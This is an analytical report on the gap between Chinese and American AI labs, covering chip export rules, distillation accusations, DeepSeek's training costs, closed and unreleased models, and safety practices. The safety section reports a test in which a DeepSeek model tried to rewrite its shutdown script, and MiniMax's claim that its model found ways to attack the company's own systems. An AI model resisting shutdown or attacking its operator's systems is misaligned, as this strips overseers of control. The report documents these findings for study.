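Within days of the rule, four of the main Chinese developers were reported to be facing delays or slower growth. The evidence is better for Tencent and Alibaba, because they made public statements. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for about a year and recover its earlier pace in 2028. It also planned to train its next model on Chinese chips. EconoTimes relays both statements from Bloomberg's programme. Tencent's admission is fairly credible, because a listed company gains little by telling investors that a product is late.

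The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot rely on unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose story The Business Times published on 26 November. Two of them said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One blamed the delay partly on American labs' improved defences against distillation. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

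The chip rule took effect only 11 days before the end of November, so it is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai to miss its November date. At most, it explains the further delay into 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it perform as well as models around three or four times its size.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. This forecast is for the worst case, and the rule may leave Moonshot with some access. Yearly releases would let the lag grow much larger between launches. If each new Moonshot model started five months behind, as Kimi K3 did on Epoch AI's index, and no other Chinese lab did better in between, the lag just before the next launch would be 11 months with releases every six months and 17 months with yearly releases.

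### Does less compute mean a longer lag?

A lab with more chips can train larger models, give them more post-training, run more experiments at once and serve more customers. America's advantage in chips is also growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the peak speed of Huawei's best next year, and Sun expects the gap between models to widen as American companies adopt the new Nvidia chips.

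Chinese labs have nevertheless kept up surprisingly well through four years of export controls. But during that time Chinese companies relied on old stocks of chips, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. The stocks are running down and the new rule targets the data centres, so the labs' past progress is not a very reliable guide to how well they will keep up in future.

A better reply is that labs keep finding ways to get more ability from less compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better methods rather than more compute. Claude's history offers some support. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were nearly equal at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Post-training made most of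 the difference. It uses compute too, but a lab can improve it without first building a bigger model.

Kaplan's figure also implies that Chinese hardware could train a strong model. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at low precision. Training usually needs higher precision, which halves the speed. If Huawei achieved 30% of that halved speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. backslashN worried on LessWrong that dangerous models might soon need too little compute for governments to monitor.

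But before a lab can do a successful training run, it has to run many experiments to find out which data and methods work. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Moonshot might be able to train a copy of last spring's Claude at Horinger if it knew exactly how Anthropic had trained it, but Anthropic does not publish its methods in full.

Better methods also help whoever has more chips. Nesov gives a hypothetical example in which Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and new methods make training three times as efficient. A rival with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2.

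Efficiency gains do limit how long the lag can get. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any level of ability to a third every year, and that Chinese labs learn them at once. A Chinese lab with a third of an American lab's compute would then be a year behind. With a seventh, the ratio between the two countries' totals, it would be about 21 months behind:

ln 7 / ln 3 ≈ 1.8 years

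The measured lag is much shorter than this, perhaps because methods are improving faster than threefold a year, or because the best Chinese labs have more than a seventh of the compute of their American rivals. The second explanation is plausible because so many companies share the American total. Having the most compute also does not guarantee the best model. SpaceX owns the largest data centre, but its Grok models do not rank first.

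The shortage probably lengthens the lag, but by much less than the national totals suggest. Alibaba's next model should be better evidence than any of these calculations, because it can be compared with the company's own Nvidia-trained models.

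## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips. Some US officials say the main reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. There is good evidence that several Chinese labs have done this with American models, often in breach of the providers' terms, but it is much less clear how much it has helped them.

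### How distillation works

A developer collects a large set of prompts, has a strong model (the teacher) answer them, discards the poor answers and trains a weaker model (the student) on the rest. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

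The original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, passes on more information. For each token, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible choice:

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. If the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 35%, the student learns from a single example that both words fit. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the chosen word, say "large", so the loss reduces to −log q("large"), and the student needs many more examples to learn that "big" also fits. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed services don't expose what the original technique needs, so "distillation" now mostly means using a model to write training data.

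This data is most useful in supervised fine-tuning, an early part of post-training in which the student imitates good answers. It is much less useful in reinforcement learning, which comes later and now accounts for more of a model's final ability. Most of the compute in that stage goes to generating the student's own attempts at tasks, which another model's attempts can't replace. A teacher model can still write the tasks or grade the results.

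Distillation is good at teaching a student model a way of working, such as how to lay out a chain of reasoning, and at getting it started in an unfamiliar subject. It also passes on quirks. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that this is why some Chinese models claim to be Claude. The results are hard to predict. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Safeguards are unlikely to carry over, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

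### What breaks the rules

Much distillation is ordinary. Labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many developers train on the outputs of open-weight models whose licences allow it. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

The dispute is about closed models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that opens an account under a false identity and trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's rules on both access and the use of outputs.

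People disagree about whether this is also theft. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Lambert adds that American academics and open-model builders used to worry about the same terms, and that no company has acted against the smaller ones. That partly supports China's complaint of a double standard, although a university project is hardly comparable to millions of requests from fraudulent accounts.

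### The accusations and their numbers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Euronext, it told two senators in June that people affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June. The last column below uses Lambert's rough guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

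| Company | Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, was fine-tuned on about 20 billion tokens of data. He thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. By that standard, MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share was tiny, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. But these are only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and the labs could also have used other companies' models.

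Anthropic's account of how it identified the labs is fairly specific. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check any of this without Anthropic's records, and none of the three labs had replied when TechInformed covered the accusations.

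In a memo to a House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of finding new ways to disguise those efforts, according to Taipei Times (2026). Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Mahmood told Congress in April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies. The American companies are rivals with a shared interest in stopping distillation, but it's unlikely that they all invented their accusations.

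### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement.

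The three agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is a weak argument, because the number of requests a lab makes does not show how much its models improve.

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1's release on 20 January 2025, so they can only have contributed to later updates. Two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model under a permissive licence. None of this refutes the central claim, but the lists seem to combine different versions of DeepSeek's models and to mix permitted uses with prohibited ones.

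The advisory also says Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

This reply is weaker than it sounds. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was restricted three days later. The 1 July date is presumably when access reopened, so Moonshot could also have collected answers in June. Nobody could train a model like K3 from scratch in that time, but a late round of fine-tuning is much quicker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one illicit distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Lambert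 still thinks that, given the timing, Fable probably had no effect on K3. Xian's argument also doesn't address the older Claude and GPT models on Moonshot's list.

### What Chinese documents show

The Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November is easier to check because much of it relies on what Chinese researchers have published. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. These records describe researchers collecting American models' answers, companies building software to automate the work, and specialist staff preparing the results for training.

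In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan reported using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to do this planning.

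These papers show that distillation is routine in China, well beyond the six companies in the advisory. But they mostly concern small models and old teacher models, such as GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. The papers are poor evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their best models, which is what matters for the gap at the frontier.

The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

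### Beijing's replies

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that the practice was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Such a broad denial is hard to believe, given what Alibaba's researchers had published. In September, the ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

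Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against real intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no firm commitments.

### Is the ability borrowed?

Kratsios argued in an April memo that distillers can't reproduce American models' full abilities and can only make similar models to sell for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). If Chinese labs learn mainly from released American models, their own models should always trail those models and be weakest on tasks where the labs can't get an American model's answers.

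Chinese labs trail American ones, but this isn't proof that they depend on the outputs of American models. They would also trail if they were short of chips or if they copied American ideas without using the outputs. Epoch AI notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute.

The uneven results by subject are a better test. The Decoder thought Kimi K3's weak cyber scores supported the accusations, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little for K3 to learn from. This explanation is reasonable for K3 but fits other results badly. Z.ai would have faced the same blocks, yet its GLM-5.3 came out a month later and scored almost twice as high on the same exploit test. K3 was also far behind in expert mathematics, and Lambert says US labs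 are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark, even though American companies' models readily answer questions about both subjects.

It may be true that American services hide most of a model's reasoning, and that a student model learns very little from a bare answer to a hard mathematics problem. The prediction would then be that a lab training on those answers is weak at hard problems, rather than weak where the teacher model refuses to answer. But a lab with too little compute for reinforcement learning would also be weak at hard problems, so that weakness wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

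Different priorities could also explain some of the pattern. Customers pay for coding and office work, so a lab with limited compute has good reason to concentrate on them. This would help explain why K3 beat Fable 5 in Arena's ranking for website design, which is hard to attribute to copying Fable.

A student model can also outperform its teachers. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. Having several teachers makes this easier. Suppose one American model scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 90, so both average 75. A student that reaches 90% of the better teacher's score in each subject would average 81, ahead of both, without beating either teacher at its best subject. Distillation therefore sets no firm limit on a lab's overall score, though it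 can't supply an ability that none of the teachers has.

### The main cause or one of several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends on distillation "in significant part".

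Most of the technical arguments favour the view that distillation is one of several causes. Lambert does not consider it crucial to Chinese labs' post-training, and expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and calls its effect oversold. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, and so knows the technique well but has a stake in its reputation. Beren argues that Chinese labs could hire human experts to write out solutions, as Western labs do for billions of dollars, but distil because it is cheaper.

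A lab can build a reasoning model without a teacher, and the best direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1 paper. As well as R1, DeepSeek trained a version that skipped the imitation stage and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The process was less efficient and the results were rougher, but it worked. Microsoft later did the same with its own model, though Beren doubts that the company kept every example of AI reasoning out of the training data, since the internet is now full of them. These experiments don't show how much longer Kimi K3 would have taken to build without a teacher.

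Distillation and the chip shortage also overlap as explanations. A lab that can't buy enough chips can instead pay an American company to generate training data on that company's chips. Lambert describes this as a shortcut to more compute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing one expensive answer many times. If distillation does partly make up for a lack of chips, better defences against it would make the chip controls more effective, as Anthropic argues.

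Cutting off access would be the clearest test of how much Chinese labs depend on the outputs of American models. Existing models would keep what they have learned, but development of the next ones should slow. Kratsios predicted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that distilled abilities might not hold up as detection improved. According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, the setback would be only temporary and would hurt independent labs most, because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 may be an early sign, since one person blamed the delay partly on better American defences, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the November chip rule.

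### What American developers have taken from Chinese labs

Ideas have also gone the other way. The best example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and later used for R1. Older methods usually trained a second large model to estimate how well the first should do on each task. GRPO saves that expense by having the model answer each question several times and comparing the answers with each other:

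advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The Allen Institute for AI and Nvidia have both used GRPO to train reasoning models.

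OpenAI released a reasoning model months before DeepSeek released R1, but kept its methods secret. DeepSeek published a method that others could follow.

American companies also build directly on Chinese models. Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that, under current rules, an American start-up may freely train on Kimi's answers but not on Claude's or GPT's. If the accusations against Moonshot, Kimi's developer, are true, some American start-ups are indirectly training on the outputs of American models.

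OpenAI and Anthropic reveal so little about how they train their models that outsiders can't tell how much they have learned from Chinese papers.

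## What outsiders cannot see

Nearly every estimate of the gap compares models that outsiders can test, but labs on both sides also have unreleased models. Chinese labs usually publish more than American ones about how they built the models they release, but they reveal very little about their unreleased models, total spending, chips, training data or security. If American labs hold models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the real gap is wider than the gap between released models.

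### What Chinese labs publish

Weights are the best source because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, see how its parts fit together and test it as often as they like, without taking the developer's word. A technical report adds how the developer trained the model. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of chips (2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the hours each stage took. OpenAI and Anthropic publish none of these numbers for their best models. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert called the amount of detail in DeepSeek's report the striking part of the release.

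| Source | What outsiders can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Size, design and abilities | Training data, cost, unreleased models |
| Technical reports | Methods, and sometimes chips and hours | Failed runs, earlier research, the data itself |
| Interviews and talks | Aims, worries and shortages | Whatever the speaker leaves out |
| Papers, patents and job notices | Research topics and hiring plans | Whether the work went into a leading model |
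| Stock-exchange filings | Revenue, losses and research spending | The cost of any one model |

Interviews in Chinese can be surprisingly frank. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes one in which DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Patents and job notices are less direct evidence, but Reuters used them, along with academic papers, to show how common distillation is in China.

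Z.ai and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that MiniMax raised $619 million. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so outsiders can follow these two labs' revenue, losses and research budgets from year to year. They can't do this for DeepSeek, which is privately owned. Alibaba and Tencent also publish accounts, but AI is only one part of their much larger businesses.

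The labs' ties to the state are harder to trace. In January 2025, the US government put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to the lab. Luong describes "sustained state support" for AI, including offers by three regional governments to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. But ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that the state has spent heavily on chips and has only begun to fund the labs. Both accounts can be true if most of the support goes to hardware, power and customers. Neither reveals what officials ask of the labs in private.

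### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known and most widely misread number that any Chinese lab has published is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of training V3, the model from which it later made R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
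| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own chips, so nobody actually paid the total. DeepSeek also says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (ablation experiments test what each part of a design contributes). *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists salaries, data and failed runs as missing costs. When R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire AI budgets.

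The figure is believable for what it covers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reproduces it from the report's other numbers. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 times that is 2.66 million. That only shows that DeepSeek's numbers agree with each other, but the standard rule for training compute gives a more independent check. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so:

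6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

To do this in 2.664 million hours, each chip had to average about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 17% of an H800's peak speed at low precision. That speed is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a slightly different formula and predicted 2.5 million hours, about 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported.

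A fair comparison for DeepSeek V3's final training run is another company's final run. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as V3 took, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges the model no better than V3. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. Most of the difference comes from the design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek therefore saved a lot, but only on one part of the cost of building a model.

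Critics of the $5.6 million figure often cite SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, which estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. This isn't the true cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

The two numbers are compatible, because a company can own billions of dollars' worth of equipment and still do one training run for a few million. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's access at roughly 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If those chips run constantly for four years and the $944 million covers the same period, each chip costs about $1.45 an hour, and V3's 2.788 million hours cost about $4 million.

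DeepSeek later reported in the journal *Nature* that R1 had cost $294,000 to train, but that covers only the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. TechSpot describes a run of 80 hours on 512 chips, or about 41,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $82,000, so the rest of the $294,000 must have gone on other steps. Adding V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes research, staff and failed experiments.

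Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the V3 project spent on compute beyond the final training run. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version during V3's initial training, so any expensive failures probably happened in earlier and smaller runs. The published report is consistent with the final run using a tenth of the project's compute, which would put the total compute cost at about $56 million, or half, which would put it at about $11 million.

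Similarly, DeepSeek did not acknowledge owning Nvidia A100 chips, which it had used for early experiments, until the supplementary material of the *Nature* paper.

### Closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai

In spring 2026, two of the labs best known for open weights began keeping some of their strongest models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own service, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Chang, in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, also lists Alibaba's image generator Wan2.7-Image. Tencent and Baidu already sold their main models this way.

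ChinaTalk thinks the reason was money. Chinese labs have far less than American ones, and a company that gives away its best model makes it easy for others to sell the same service. This seems more likely than a wish for secrecy, but either way, outsiders can test a closed model only in the form its developer offers, and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time.

ChinaTalk expected the trend to continue, but Alibaba partly reversed it in the summer. On 12 August it published the weights of Qwen3.8, its first such release from its top "Max" tier, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). The version on Alibaba's own service has extra features, so the download isn't quite the same product to test. Z.ai also went back to open weights for its leading models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported in October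 that GLM-5.3 was available to download.

The Chinese government could close the models itself. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 October, two ministries published a draft list of export controls that included 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities.

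Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 are all above that size, so the rule would affect most of the Chinese models that come closest to the frontier. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese experts who say that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's computers. Foreign customers could therefore keep using the models, but foreign researchers might lose the ability to examine them.

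### Travel limits on lab staff

Outsiders also learn about Chinese labs by talking to the people who work there, and this is becoming harder. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. In September it reported that some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) relays both reports.

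The limits are not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether every restricted employee's family faces them. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, but there is public evidence that the rules have tightened. On 15 September, China began enforcing new regulations that let officials stop people from leaving if they are deemed a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, some university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies.

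The stated aim of the limits is to stop technology from leaking. Bloomberg connects officials' worries to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. The limits make the gap harder to judge, mainly because fewer senior Chinese researchers will attend foreign conferences, where they might mention what their labs are working on. The limits could also distort counts of researchers who return to China, because the data don't distinguish those who can no longer leave from those who are happy to stay.

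### Safety reports and open weights

Chinese labs have published little about how they test their models for danger. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, that is, no document setting out which risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. When SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

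DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the best open-weight model and with the best closed ones, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains:

- If the new model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary safety checks.
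- If it equals or beats the best open-weight model but is still short of the frontier, DeepSeek has to do more analysis and an internal committee has to approve the release.
- If it reaches the frontier, DeepSeek also needs documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's limits.

This is better than publishing nothing, but outsiders will find it hard to check. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The tiers are also relative, so if another company publishes a dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek can put an equally dangerous but slightly weaker one through fewer checks. DeepSeek will now have to measure how close its unreleased models are to the American frontier in each area. Outsiders want to know this, but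 DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the results.

Open weights make up for some of this. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports DeepSeek's argument that they let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and recent tests support it. SaferAI could run all its tests on GLM-5.2, but it couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because Claude kept refusing. The refusals are good for safety, but they left SaferAI knowing less about what Claude can do.

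Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with the safeguards on, and 40% of the time without them. Outsiders can rarely run that comparison on an American model. CAISI can, because the companies give it versions without the outer safeguards, but a university or a foreign non-profit usually has to test the public version.

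Testers who run a model's weights on their own machines can also be sure which model is answering. Gizmodo reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests on to Claude. If a company did that, a test of its online service might partly measure an American model.

Downloading a model doesn't reveal everything its developer has, though. When MiniMax launched M4 in December, it left some abilities out of the public version and said it would offer them to a small number of Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax says that in its own tests M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and found ways to attack the company's own systems, which MiniMax then strengthened. Outsiders can't check these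 claims, which are good publicity for the company. If they are true, tests of the public version underestimate what MiniMax has built.

### Unreleased American models

In autumn 2026 American labs repeatedly showed that they had models the public couldn't use. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of an error. The same week, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, found by an internal Anthropic model, that refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers.

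These results are excellent evidence that the models exist and are very good at mathematics, but they show little else. Outsiders could not measure how well the models did on programming or office work, or what they cost to run. A lab also chooses which results to publish. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on roughly one in eleven.

Labs do not release all of their models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

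Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, as 刘 notes. The postponement slows Anthropic's actual progress, while the pause on releases only delays when outsiders can see that progress. If the release pause lasts, Chinese models will appear to catch up with Anthropic's, whether or not they really do.

### From the public lag to the internal lag

The public lag compares the dates when the two countries' labs released models of the same ability. The internal lag compares the dates when they first built such models, released or not. Each side's release date is its building date plus a delay, so:

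public lag = (Chinese building date + Chinese delay) − (US building date + US delay)

Rearranging this gives:

internal lag = public lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay

The figures in this table are invented, apart from the public lag of seven months, which is close to Epoch AI's average.

| Public lag | US release delay | Chinese release delay | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 1 month | 9 months |
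| 7 months | 3 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

In the first row, a US lab finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. A Chinese lab finishes an equal model on 1 October and releases it on 1 November. The releases are seven months apart, but the internal lag, the time between the two finish dates, is nine months. In the last row, the Chinese lab finishes on 1 July, so the internal lag is six months.

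By the same formula, a longer American delay would shrink the public lag even if Chinese labs came no closer. In the first row, if US labs waited five months instead of three and the internal lag stayed at nine, the public lag would fall to five months. If Chinese labs also began to wait three months, the public lag would return to seven.

The formula still works for a model that is never released, because the delay applies to a level of ability rather than a particular product. The delay for GPT-6.1 Astra's level of ability lasted until another American model matched it and was released to the public.

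Labs almost never announce when they finish a model, so the delay between finishing a model and releasing it is mostly unknown. Sometimes a model leaves a public trace before its release, and the delay is at least the time between the trace and the release.

| Model | First public trace in 2026 | Public release at the same level | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 9 June, if Claude Fable 5 matched it | about 2 months |
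| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 17 November, if GPT-6.2 Astra matched it | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 October | 17 November, if GPT-6.2 Astra matched it | 6 weeks |
| Qwen3.8 | 20 July | 3 August | 2 weeks |

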